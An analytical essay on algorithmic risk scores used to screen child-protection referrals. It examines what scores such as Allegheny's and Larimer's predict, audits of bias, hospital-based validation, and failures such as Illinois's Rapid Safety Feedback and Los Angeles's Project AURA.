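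Smart and colleagues object more generally to applying group statistics to individuals. They argue that a model can give the rate of re-arrest among 10,000 prisoners but cannot explain why a particular prisoner is likely to be re-arrested. That is true, but a screener does not need a causal explanation to decide whether someone should visit a home. She also uses group statistics when she relies on her own judgment. If she worries more about a bruise on a baby than on a ten-year-old, she is drawing on what she knows about babies and ten-year-olds in general.

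Rare mistakes are a more serious problem. Humphreys pointed out that some errors are too rare to affect a system's statistics but have grave consequences. If a county handles 14,000 referrals a year and its tool gives a low score to one infant who then dies, the tool's AUC will hardly change. A worker who knows only that the tool is reliable on average has no protection against such errors, but a rule about how to use the score can offer some. In Allegheny, for example, a low score never makes screening out the default when a child under seven is in the household.

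A tool may also be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgment. Durán therefore defines reliability as a tendency to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, which a record of past successes may not establish. Douglas County's users needed separate evidence that their model worked there, since its developers had not used the county's records. Populations also change over time, and Smart and colleagues recommend checking periodically that a model still fits the people it is meant for.

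### Is a score like an instrument?

People rely on instruments they do not understand. Durán and Jongsma give the example of MRI scanners, whose workings doctors often cannot fully explain. Doctors are still responsible for how they use the scanners, because they understand enough to stay in control of them.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks what justifies this reliance. Some instruments depend on a physical process. Mercury expands when it gets warmer whether or not anyone knows why, and seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on telescopes that the optics of the time could not fully explain. Duede also counts as instruments procedures based on theory, such as computer simulations and regression. No physical law guarantees their results, so scientists have to know the principles behind the procedure and the conditions under which those principles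 hold.

A risk score is calculated from records, so it doesn't track danger as directly as a thermometer tracks temperature. If a violent man moves in with a family tonight, the children are in more danger, but their score stays the same until a record about him reaches the county's data. Errors also take longer to find, because anyone can check a thermometer in boiling water within minutes, but checking a score that predicts whether a court will remove a child within two years takes two years.

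The score is more like Duede's theory-based procedures. He argues that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is not one of them, because scientists cannot state the rules a network has learned and so cannot tell when those rules will fail. Good test results do not solve the problem, because the test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, and the network may later be used on different ones. The argument does not apply directly to a LASSO model, since Duede counts regression as an instrument and statisticians know how the LASSO selects and adds features.

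But they have no theory that explains the weights. It is hard to see why a referral made before noon would help predict a child's future, and the LASSO kept that feature only because it improved predictions in old records. The case for relying on the score therefore depends mostly on past performance, which Duede considers insufficient grounds for relying on deep learning. The main difference is that a LASSO model's developers can see which features the score depends on, so they have a better chance of noticing when a feature's meaning changes.

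### Is a score like an expert's opinion?

Most patients could not assess their doctor's reasoning even if they heard all of it. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson can have good reasons to believe an expert even if she has not done the research, could not do it and might not understand the evidence. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, applies this argument to opaque AI. In her view, patients trust doctors because institutions such as licensing and board certification verify doctors' expertise. If similar institutions verified an opaque system, people could have good reason to trust it too.

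Ross limits the argument to systems for which no person or transparent model has already done the task on the intended scale, no transparent model could practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available. She adds that the last condition is not met if people could explain the model but are unwilling to spend the resources.

Allegheny's tool does not seem to meet any of these conditions. Screeners handled all the county's referrals without a model until 2016. The LASSO is fairly transparent and predicted as well as the more complicated alternatives. The workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed knew little about the tool, partly because its designers had chosen not to tell them more. Ross's conditions concern whether an agency should use an opaque system, so they do not show that an individual screener is wrong to believe a score. But the county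 cannot use them to justify opacity that better training could reduce.

The comparison with experts also has limits. Duede points out that one can trust a mathematician's word for a theorem only because somebody has checked the proof. A chain of trust has to end with a person who has the evidence. He argues that nobody can examine a deep learning model's reasons, if it has any. With a LASSO score, the chain can end with the developers, who have the weights and test results, or preferably with outside researchers who have checked both.

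A paediatrician can explain to a screener why she thinks an injury is suspicious, and may change her mind on learning that the child was in a car accident. Ferreira acknowledges in *Inscrutable processes* that people cannot exchange reasons this way with an inscrutable algorithm, but defends following its guidance as a *division of deliberative labour*, in which some do the reasoning and others benefit from the result. For example, a small child who stays away from the stove because her parents told her to avoids a burn even if she does not understand heat.

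Ferreira assumes that the guidance works, so the argument cannot show that any particular score should be followed. In the stove example, the child who merely obeys does not know that a hot iron is also dangerous, or that a cold stove is harmless. Similarly, a screener who has learned only to act on high scores cannot recognise when a high score means little.

### Human judgment is opaque too

Defenders of opaque models often reply that critics apply a double standard. A screener cannot observe the mental process that made one call seem more worrying than another, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that influenced her. In a disagreement Ross describes, Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many proposed rules would require more transparency from AI than is normally required of people, and more than is necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh agreed in 2022 that there may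 be a double standard but considered the stricter demands on AI appropriate.

The reply is stronger if the alternative to the model is also less accurate. In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on outcomes such as reoffending and success in training. The rules did at least as well in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons in 2000 and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better than experts in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In the rest, experts and statistical methods were about equally accurate.

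These results are a good reason not to prefer a screener's unaided judgment merely because it is human. They are weaker evidence for relying on an opaque score, because the studies do not show that every statistical tool works, and many of the rules they tested were short formulas that anyone could have calculated by hand. The results support replacing intuition with a transparent checklist as much as they support replacing it with a 126-feature model.

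There are also reasons to ask more of a model than of a person. A flaw in the model affects every family the county scores, while a screener's blind spot affects only the calls she takes. Colleagues can question a screener about a decision and tell her what she overlooked. The double-standard argument shows that opacity alone does not disqualify a score, but a county still needs just as much evidence before it uses one.

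### Is a justified belief enough to justify a decision?

Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's prediction without being justified in acting on it. They describe an algorithm that detects an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the prediction and want to put safety first. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a commentary on the paper, agrees that a doctor can be justified in believing that a patient has cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy, but adds that the line between questions of knowledge and questions of value is not always clear, especially in medicine.

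Two screeners can agree about what a score means and still make opposite decisions if they weigh the possible errors differently. Suppose that a later removal means the child needed an investigation. If a screener considers it r times as bad to miss such a child as to investigate a family needlessly, she should screen in whenever the chance of removal is above 1/(1 + r). A child with a 14% chance of removal is above the threshold if r is 10, which makes it 9%, but below it if r is 5, which makes it 17%.

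An accurate prediction can even suggest the wrong action. Durán discusses a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The statistics were correct, but they reflected differences in the care patients had received, while doctors tended to assume that the model compared patients who had received the same care. A doctor who gave asthma patients less care because of their low risk could take away the care that had kept it low. Similarly, in child protection, if help from the county had kept families with a certain kind of record together, children with such records would tend to score low. A screener who closed their cases because of those scores might deprive them of that help.

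Smart and colleagues go further and argue that reliability cannot morally justify high-stakes decisions at all, because such decisions must be open to challenge and someone must answer for them. A prisoner with a high risk score, for example, cannot tell the model about extenuating circumstances. They propose a "moral wrapper" of human procedures that let people contest an output and hold those responsible to account, rather than making the model itself transparent.

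This suggests a reply to those who think that only a transparent algorithm is acceptable. The agency has to justify its decision, and explaining the algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that doctors need to be able to explain what a recommended treatment would mean for the patient, but not how the algorithm arrived at the recommendation. If a caller reports that a two-year-old was alone in a flat all night, the screener can justify an investigation by citing the report, the child's age and the legal definition of neglect. Saying only that the software added 126 weighted numbers and got a high total would describe the algorithm completely but would not justify the investigation.

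The reply is less convincing when the score decides a close case. The screener then has to say that the allegation alone left her undecided and that the family's records put the child in a high-risk group. She can say this without knowing how much weight each record gets. But her justification now depends on the records, so someone has to be able to find any mistakes in them. The screener cannot look for mistakes unless she knows which records the score uses.

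### Counting the evidence once

The worker needs the same knowledge to combine the score with what the caller tells her. Suppose a child in Larimer scores 15, which means a 14% chance of removal. Suppose also that, among children with this score, callers make this kind of report three times as often about those whom courts later remove as about the rest.

Of 1,000 children who score 15, courts will remove 140 and leave 860 at home. If callers make such a report about 30% of the 140 and 10% of the 860, they will report 42 children whom courts remove and 86 who stay at home. A child with both the score and the report therefore has a 42 in 128 chance of removal, or about 33%.

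The same calculation is shorter with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. One triples the odds to account for the call, then converts them back into a percentage.

| Evidence | Odds of removal | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 15 | 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.163 | 14% |
| Score and call | 0.163 × 3 = 0.488 | 33% |
| Score, call and family history counted again | 0.488 × 2 = 0.977 | 49% |

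In the last row, the screener mistakenly doubles the odds after finding several earlier referrals, because families with such a history are at higher risk. The model already used those referrals to calculate the score of 15. A child with a long history and a child without one can both score 15 if other features make up the difference, and if the model is well calibrated for both groups, each child's chance is 14%. Counting the history twice raises the screener's estimate from one in three to one in two.

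A screener can also make the opposite mistake of believing that the Larimer score already includes the current allegation. She will then leave the chance at 14% when it should be 33%. In Allegheny, the score already reflects the allegation's category but not its details, so the right answer lies between the two. Suppose a score there also meant 14%, and the factor of three was the product of 1.5 for the category and 2 for the details. Only the factor of 2 would be new information, so the chance would be about 25%.

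Few screeners will do these sums during a call, and the factors are rarely known precisely. But even to judge roughly whether a fact should add to her concern, a screener has to know whether the score already includes it. She therefore needs to know the model's inputs, though not its arithmetic. Knowing the inputs also helps her see which errors matter. A mistake in a father's jail record can change a score in Allegheny but not in Douglas County, whose model leaves out such records.

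## What does a high score predict, and is that what workers need to know?

A screener also has to know what event a score predicts, and Allegheny County has described that event in at least three ways. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services refers on its web page to the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but in its April 2024 report it refers to the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order a removal. The department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) adds a condition, describing one of the two scores in the tool's first version as the risk of placement "if the referral is screened-in".

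Harm and removal do not always occur together. If a stepfather beats a boy and nobody calls the hotline again, the developers would have counted the boy as not having the target outcome. If a court places a girl in foster care because the police have arrested her only parent, the developers would have counted her as having it, whether or not anyone had hurt her. The 2024 description is therefore much closer to what the model does. But its words about safety problems are the county's explanation of why judges order removals, and the training data record only the removals, not the reasons for them.

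The condition in the 2018 document, that the agency investigates the report, also applies to Allegheny's second version. Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Tool* (2019) likewise describes that state's score as a prediction of whether a report will lead to a removal if the agency investigates it. A screener is deciding whether the agency should investigate at all, so she would also want to know what will happen to the child if it doesn't.

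### Why the developers chose removal

Agencies record reports, findings, services and court orders, but not harm itself. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, point out that nobody can directly observe the risk of future maltreatment, so developers train their models on proxies such as new referrals or foster care placements. According to Grimon and Mills, the developers of Larimer's tool chose to predict removal because it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own data, although officials have some discretion over it.

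The alternatives to predicting removal have worse problems. A new referral requires only that somebody call again, which is why Allegheny stopped predicting it. A substantiated allegation is a finding by the agency's own investigator, while a removal order at least needs the agreement of a judge outside the agency. Deaths are unambiguous, but there are only about 2,000 a year in the whole country, so no county has enough to fit a model with hundreds of weights. Counting removals over two years gives developers many more cases to learn from than counting them over a few weeks would, but the removal may then follow a different incident from the one the caller is reporting.

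Critics object that removal is still partly the agency's own decision. Its workers investigate the family, form an opinion of the parents and ask the court to act, so a model fitted to removals may predict which children the agency tends to remove rather than which children are in danger. The invented figures below show how much these two predictions can differ. In this example, courts remove only endangered children, but workers discover the danger twice as often in group A, perhaps because its families use public clinics whose staff report what they see.

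| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children in referrals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Children in serious danger | 100 | 100 |
| Children whom courts remove | 60 | 30 |
| Chance of removal | 6% | 3% |
| Chance of serious danger | 10% | 10% |

A model that gave children in group A a 6% chance of removal and children in group B a 3% chance would be perfectly calibrated if those shares of each group were removed. A worker who read the figures as a measure of danger would wrongly conclude that children in group A were at twice the risk. Checking the model against more removals would not reveal the mistake, because the new records would show the same pattern.

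There is some evidence that workers' impressions matter this much. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which a worker's opinion of the risk could explain most of the variation in whether children were taken from home, even when workers filled in a standard assessment. The paper also analyses workers' risk ratings, rather than removals, in assessments from Washington State. One of the strongest predictors of the overall rating was how well the worker thought the parents cooperated with the agency. With each additional point of concern about cooperation, the odds that the worker saw continuing risk to the child rose by about half. A parent who refuses help may have something to hide, or may simply distrust an agency that can take her children away. If workers carry such impressions into court, a model fitted to the results will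 give weight to whatever records correlate with those impressions.

The ACLU adds that the tool can influence the outcome it predicts. A high score makes an investigation more likely, investigations lead to removals, and each removal then counts as a correct prediction. Allegheny keeps the score from investigators so that they cannot treat it as evidence against a parent, but the score can still lead to the investigation. This feedback can hardly have affected the data behind the second version. Its developers used referrals from 2010 to 2014, and nearly all the two-year periods had ended by the time screeners saw their first scores in August 2016. The danger is greater if the county refits the model to later removals or uses them to show how accurate it is. The older removals have a different weakness, because they reflect the habits of workers who decided without a score.

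### From a score to a number of children

The table applies Larimer's predicted chances of removal to groups of 50 children.

| Score | Predicted chance of removal | Removed, out of 50 | Not removed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.5% | Probably none | Probably all 50 |
| 15 | 14% | About 7 | About 43 |
| 20 | 48% | About 24 | About 26 |

Even a child with the highest possible score, 20, is slightly more likely to stay at home than to go into foster care. A worker who treats a 20 as proof that a child will go into foster care would be wrong in 26 of 50 cases.

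In Douglas County, a score of 20 meant a 35% chance of removal, so a worker there should expect 17 or 18 removals among 50 children with that top score, six or seven fewer than in Larimer. For Allegheny, the ACLU cites a 2018 analysis in which courts removed fewer than half of the children who scored 20. In the test data for the tool's second version, the figure was around 55%.

The percentages can also go out of date, because the developers set Larimer's scale with referrals from 2010 to 2014. If each score covers a twentieth of the children, and scores from 16 to 19 all mean at least a 14% chance of removal, the table implies that courts remove at least 6% of all referred children. During the trial, which began in November 2020, they removed 2%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the trial lasted only 17 months and researchers followed some children for only a few weeks.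 Courts still removed children with higher scores more often. But a ranking can stay accurate when its percentages no longer are, so a worker who relies on "48%" needs someone to have checked that figure against recent outcomes.

### The ACLU's audit of Allegheny's tool

Who gets a high score also depends on design decisions other than the choice of target outcome. In 2023 the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights questions, published an audit of several of these decisions. Allegheny had given the auditors anonymised records with roughly 800 variables, much like those used for the second version of its model, as well as the weights of several versions and three months of live data from early 2021. Most of their results concern the model in use in July 2021, which they call version 2.1. Rittenhouse and colleagues date a third version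 to 2019, so the two groups probably number the updates differently.

The auditors first examined how the software turns several children's scores into one. In their example, a caller reports concerns about a five-year-old who scores 5. His 10-year-old sibling scores 10, and his 15-year-old sibling scores 18. The screener sees the high-risk message because of the 15-year-old's score, even though the call was about the five-year-old, whose score is low.

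The auditors found that similar shares of Black and non-Black families had each individual score, except at the two ends of the scale. But the household rule would have put 33% of Black households in the high-risk group, compared with 20% of other households. (The auditors counted a household as Black if the records listed at least one person on the referral as Black.) Household size does not explain the gap. Larger households have more chances of containing a high score, but Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

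Allegheny does not show only the alleged victim's score because its staff must assess every child on a referral, and the county's own documents call the choice of alleged victim "somewhat arbitrary". That does not justify hiding the individual scores, and Larimer's display lists them all. The household rule also affects what a worker can conclude from the tool's published accuracy. The developers mostly compared each child's score with what happened to that child, so an AUC of 0.76 describes individual scores, which an Allegheny screener does not see. When the auditors tested household scores instead, they sometimes found a lower AUC and more false positives.

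When the auditors refitted the model without juvenile probation records, its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. It fell by the same amount when they instead removed the "ever-in" features, which record whether someone in the household has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for various public benefits. A drop of 0.002 means that, in 1,000 pairs of a removed child and a child who stayed at home, the model gives the removed child the higher score in about two fewer pairs.

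These features matter much more than that for some families. In 27% of Black households, someone had a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other households, and an ever-in feature never expires. The auditors also found that some otherwise identical records scored up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had used public behavioural health services. A family that pays for private therapy would not have that record. Three points are enough to raise a score from 15 to 18, which triggers the high-risk protocol.

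The auditors conclude that keeping such features is a policy choice, because the model predicts removals almost as well without them. The AUC supports this, but it is an average over all pairs, so it could hide a larger loss of accuracy for the families with those records. Dropping the features would also remove only a small part of the racial gap in recommendations. On referrals that listed at least five people, the model would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Without the ever-in features, the gap shrank from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

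The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received no reply when they published. In its 2024 report, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services defends the tool in general terms, arguing that screening decisions have improved and racial gaps have narrowed since its introduction. These claims are relevant to whether screeners should have the tool, but a county could accept them and still decide that a parent's old jail record should not raise a score.

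### Do children with high scores come to more harm?

To find out whether a high score indicates harm as well as removal, researchers need records that child protection workers did not create. *Study in JAMA Pediatrics confirms the value of predictive risk modelling*, from the Centre for Social Data Analytics, is the developers' summary of a 2020 study that used hospital records. Vaithianathan and colleagues matched Allegheny's child protection records with those of the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh for 47,305 children in referrals from April 2010 to May 2016. They calculated the score the model would have given each child, then compared the highest-scoring 5% with the lowest-scoring 50%.

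| Reason for hospital visit | Highest 5%, per 100 children | Lowest 50%, per 100 children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

As a check, the researchers also looked at visits for cancer, which maltreatment should not affect, and found no connection with the scores. This makes it less likely that high-scoring children had more hospital visits of every kind. All the referrals came before the county introduced the tool, so no screener could have treated these children differently because of a score.

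These results are strong evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's habits, since the agency does not decide which children are injured. Vaithianathan thinks they settle the long debate about removal as a proxy for harm, but that is too strong, because the study compares removal risk with only one kind of harm in one hospital's records. Of every 100 children in the highest group, 98 had no recorded visit for an abuse injury. Some of those 98 will have suffered abuse that no doctor saw or recognised, but the figure shows how much broader removal is than the injuries used to validate it.

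Moon and colleagues also object that the hospital figures may be confounded, because agencies probably intervene with the families they consider high-risk. If those interventions prevented injuries, the study understates the connection between scores and injuries. If caseworkers sent children for medical checks, or doctors looked harder for abuse in families with a caseworker, the study overstates it. The hospital records also go back to 2002, eight years before the first referral, so some of the injuries may have preceded the report that the researchers scored. Many of the children were probably also in the data used to fit the model, so the study tests the model on a new outcome more than on new children.

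Vaithianathan also said that the tool was especially sensitive to the risk facing white children, and that the county might therefore be under-protecting them. This difference could arise because removal is a weak proxy for injury. If courts remove Black children at lower levels of danger, a white child with the same chance of removal as a Black child will have a higher chance of injury.

The comparison in Larimer avoids some of these problems. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records for children in the trial's control group, whose scores workers could not see. They combined six kinds of hospital visit into a "harm index": urgent admissions, injuries, emergency visits that good care might have prevented, visits related to drugs or alcohol, deliberate injuries, and visits in which a doctor recorded maltreatment. They left out the first 30 days after the referral, when the investigation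 itself might have led to a medical check. The index rose steadily with the score, including within the main race, sex and income groups.

Children who entered foster care during the trial had an average index 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not. (The standard deviation measures how widely the children's values are spread.) This difference suggests that removal and harm are clearly related but far from interchangeable. Workers in the control group, who had no score to consult, screened out some children who would have scored 20. The average index of these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the score contained information about harm that the workers had missed or had not acted on.

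In San Diego County, researchers made a similar comparison with a model trained to predict future contact with child protection. Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* reports that the model's risk levels were unrelated to medical visits that had no connection to maltreatment, as in the cancer check in Pittsburgh. Similar results in three places are reassuring, but they are not fully independent. The Allegheny study came from the tool's developers, and the Larimer trial was part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead.

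Hospital records are much less informative about neglect. Three quarters of the referrals in the Larimer trial included an allegation of neglect, while 43% included one of abuse. Neglect sometimes ends in hospital, as when a toddler swallows pills while nobody is watching. But a child who is often hungry, dirty or absent from school may never need a doctor, or be taken to one. Grimon and Mills count preventable emergency visits, such as some for asthma attacks, partly because they can indicate poor supervision, but a family without a regular doctor could have the same visits. Explicit codes for maltreatment are too rare to make up for these limits. The control group had about one visit with such a code for every 80 children, and the codes are known to miss most cases.

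The hospital evidence is most limited in Allegheny, where screeners use the score only for less serious reports. Hospital records are unlikely to capture most of these. The Pittsburgh hospital study also covered more serious reports, so it supports the claim that high scores are associated with injuries across the whole caseload. It supports less strongly the county's claim that the score measures the likelihood of "harm" to a boy who comes to school hungry.

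### High risk does not mean that an investigation will help

Even a perfect prediction of harm would leave out part of what a screener needs. She is choosing between investigating and not investigating, so what matters is the difference her choice would make:

benefit = chance of harm without an investigation − chance of harm with one

The Allegheny score estimates the chance that a child will be removed if the agency investigates, which is neither of these chances. The invented example below shows why ranking families by risk can differ from ranking them by benefit. Families in the first group have long histories and caseworkers who already visit every week. Those in the second have shorter histories, but a parent has recently started using drugs and nobody at the agency knows.

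| Group of 100 children | Harmed without an investigation | Harmed with an investigation | Children protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, open case | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Short history, new danger | 14 | 6 | 8 |

If the agency has time to investigate only one group, it protects four times as many children by choosing the lower-risk group. The developers' summary of the hospital study suggests that more intervention for children at high risk of removal may help reduce harm. That may be true, but the study does not show it, because it measured how often these children were injured, not what would have prevented the injuries.

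Grimon and Mills found signs that another visit to a high-scoring child in Larimer might reveal little. Many of these children already had open cases, and within the previous year the county had investigated 30% of those with the top score. Workers investigated children with high and low scores at about the same rate, with or without the tool. Grimon and Mills think workers were probably considering where a visit would do some good, what the law required and what the caller had said, rather than failing to use the information.

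The researchers also calculated what might have happened under other ways of choosing whom to investigate. They had to try a range of guesses about how much an investigation reduces harm, because the risk score does not contain that information. In one calculation, they imagined an "oracle" that knows in advance which children will have the most harmful hospital visits and sends investigators to the 30% with the worst outcomes. Even this impossible rule clearly did better than workers with the tool only if each investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation, which is about as large as the difference between children who went into foster care and children who did not.

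Risk still matters, because an investigation cannot prevent more harm than would otherwise occur. If 1 child in 200 would come to harm, investigating all 200 families can protect at most one child, and the other 199 families are investigated needlessly. A reliably low chance of harm is therefore a good reason not to investigate, while a high chance shows only that an investigation could help. But a low score indicates only a low chance of removal, which may be low because nobody has noticed the danger yet.

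The score also covers a longer period than screeners usually have in mind. Saxena and colleagues describe this mismatch in the Washington assessment, which was meant to estimate long-term risk, while caseworkers were trying to establish whether a child was being abused or neglected at the time. A removal 20 months from now and a removal next week count equally towards a two-year prediction. If a caller reports that a toddler is alone in a flat tonight, a score of 3 means that courts have seldom removed children with similar records, but somebody still has to find out whether an adult has come home.

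## Which tools failed when they were tested or used, and how was it found out?

A screener in Allegheny or Larimer can at least find out that her score predicts removal. Caseworkers in Illinois received alerts that gave some children a 90% or greater chance of death or serious injury, and the developer later said that the number did not mean that. Illinois dropped the program in 2017. Los Angeles County announced that year that it was ending its own tool, and Oregon stopped using its screening score in 2022. Only the Illinois program is known to have misled workers about real families. Los Angeles never used its tool on a live case, and Oregon's agency did not say that its scores were wrong.

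### Illinois and Rapid Safety Feedback

The Illinois program, Rapid Safety Feedback, came from Eckerd, a non-profit with a leading role in child welfare services in Hillsborough County, Florida. Eckerd had used it there to find children who could return to their parents only if caseworkers watched more closely, according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool*. Eckerd Kids' *Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback Highlighted* reports that a national commission on child abuse deaths called the approach "innovative" and suggested that states draw on it. By then Eckerd was adapting the program for five states, including Illinois.

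In Illinois, the software searched the agency's files on children alleged to have been abused and scored each child's risk of death or severe injury from 1 to 100, according to the Associated Press (2017). The scores covered the next two years, and the alerts went to front-line caseworkers, who had not been trained to use them, according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017). The *Chicago Tribune* found that the software gave 4,100 children a 90% or higher probability of death or severe injury. For 369 of them, the probability was 100%, according to Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software*. The *Tribune* described caseworkers as alarmed and overwhelmed.

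If the percentages had been right, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury within two years. In Eckerd Connects' *Response to Chicago Tribune story*, a spokesperson said that a score showed how closely a child matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, and called the wording on the state's portal "confusing". A child can match those cases closely and still be very unlikely to die. Many of the children who die of abuse and neglect are babies, so a baby matches the past cases in age, but very few babies die this way.

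A caseworker could have detected this fault with only the scores and the children's outcomes. A prediction of 100% is wrong if even one child who received it is unharmed. If five children each had a 90% chance of serious harm, the chance that all five would escape it would be 1 in 100,000, so even a small caseload would have been enough to discredit the alerts. But she would have had to follow the children for two years, and caseworkers often lose touch with a family once the case closes. An experienced worker might have doubted the alerts sooner, since she would know how rarely her cases had ended in a death, but she still could not have worked out what the scores meant.

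Eckerd also replied that 4,100 was less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed over two years. This fairly answers the complaint that the program flagged too many children, because an agency could arrange extra checks for 3% of its cases, but the "90%" is still misleading. Eckerd also said it had recommended giving the information to experienced professionals trained on the model rather than to front-line workers. These professionals could then review a case with the caseworker.

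The other complaint was that the program had failed to flag some children who died. Semaj Crosby and Itachi Boyle were both under two, and the state had investigated reports about each of them several times, but neither had a high-risk rating. Beverly Walker, the agency's director, told the *Tribune* that the program "didn't seem to be predicting much".

A few missed deaths are weak evidence for Walker's claim. Suppose that, of 150,000 children, the 4,100 with alerts had a 1% chance of serious harm and the other 145,900 had a 0.05% chance. Children with alerts would then be at 20 times the risk of the rest, which is useful to know, but 73 of the 114 children harmed would have had no alert. To find out whether Walker was right, the state would have had to count later deaths and injuries in both groups. A caseworker could not have done this because she saw only her own cases.

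There is better evidence that the program used bad records. The *Tribune* found data entry errors in two of the cases it examined. The software also failed to link many children's investigations to those of their siblings or of other adults in the home. State rules required the agency to erase allegations that investigators had judged "unfounded", so a child with several such reports could appear to have none.

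Records from Los Angeles suggest how much information a model can lose when a county erases unsubstantiated allegations. In *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (2017), Michael Nash, the retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, described an analysis of referrals that had ended in a death, a near-death or another critical incident. Among the children who died, investigators had substantiated the allegation for 99 and had not substantiated it for 167. These counts do not show which kind of allegation is more dangerous, because they leave out referrals that did not end in such an incident. But if the county had erased its unsubstantiated allegations, it would have lost part of the history of most of the children who died.

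A caseworker in Illinois might have caught some of these errors. If she knew that the agency had investigated a baby's older brother three times, a low score for the baby should have surprised her. But to recognise it as a mistake, she would have needed to know that the program was supposed to count the brother's history. Even in Allegheny County, which has its own analysts, a technical fault sometimes gave workers the wrong score over a period of more than two years, as the county confirmed to the Associated Press.

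Illinois ended the $366,000 program in December 2017. The new director may have had other reasons to end it, since The Chronicle of Social Change reports that a previous director had awarded the contract without competitive bidding and had resigned that June amid controversy over contracts for former associates. The agency then set out to change how it indexed and linked investigations, and considered asking for a law that would let it keep unproven allegations. Both plans deal with the records rather than the software, which suggests that the agency partly accepted Eckerd's view that accurate data would have produced different results. Eckerd may be right, but the workers had to use the scores that the actual data produced.

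### Whether Rapid Safety Feedback reduced harm

Other states kept the program. At the end of 2017, Eckerd listed Ohio, Indiana, Maine, Louisiana, Tennessee, Connecticut and Oklahoma as users of some version of it. In 2022, the journal *Child Abuse & Neglect* published *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process*, an evaluation of the program's use across one state.

In that state, when the model classed a child as high risk, a quality reviewer examined the investigation while it was still going on and coached the staff if necessary. The researchers compared high-risk children whose cases were handled this way with children who had the usual standard of care. They looked for severe physical abuse, sexual abuse or neglect in the 12 months after an investigation.

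The program did not reduce severe maltreatment among high-risk children. The odds ratio was 1.05, where 1 would mean no difference and below 1 would mean the program helped. If 10% of these children suffered severe maltreatment under usual care, for example, about 10.4% would with the program. The difference is so small that it is better read as a failure to help than as a sign of harm.

The study wasn't a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not correct for. It also tested the program as a whole. The model may have picked the right children while the coaching failed to change what happened to them, or the coaching may have been good but given to the wrong cases. The researchers suggest that maltreatment up to a year later may be too remote an outcome for a process designed to produce a good investigation and safety plan. This is plausible, but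 the program existed to prevent severe maltreatment.

Workers could not have discovered this result themselves, because a reviewer who coaches a caseworker cannot see what would have happened without the coaching. If she later hears that the child is safe, she will naturally think the coaching helped.

### Los Angeles and Project AURA

Los Angeles County wanted to find the same rare cases, so its Department of Children and Family Services hired the software company SAS to develop Project AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment). According to *Can an algorithm predict child abuse?*, a report by the local radio station KPCC, the algorithm gave each child a score from 0 to 1,000, and a score of 800 or more was meant as a clear signal for social workers to act quickly.

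The county also wanted workers to see the family's mental health, public health and probation records, but its lawyers were unsure whether this was legal. Francesca LeRue, a division chief, said that the department might have to give workers the score without the records it was based on. Workers would then have been unable to check the data, and they could not check the calculation either, because only SAS staff knew the details of the algorithm.

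SAS tested AURA on anonymised county records from 2013. LeRue told KPCC that the algorithm had accurately identified the children in the top range 76% of the time. According to the blog Fostering Reform (2016), this figure means that the highest-scoring 10% of referrals included 76% of the cases in which a serious event followed within six months. Most people would instead take LeRue's statement to mean that 76 of every 100 children with scores in the top range came to serious harm.

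The share of high-scoring children who came to harm, which is the number a worker would need, was far lower. Nash reported that the tool had correctly detected 171 cases and produced 3,829 false positives, so only about 4% of its flags were correct.

The 4% and the 76% can both be correct. Nash's two numbers add up to exactly 4,000, which would be the top tenth of 40,000 referrals. Both sources probably describe the same test. If they do, the full results would have looked roughly like this.

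| | Serious event | No serious event |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 171 | 3,829 |
| Not flagged | 54 | 35,946 |

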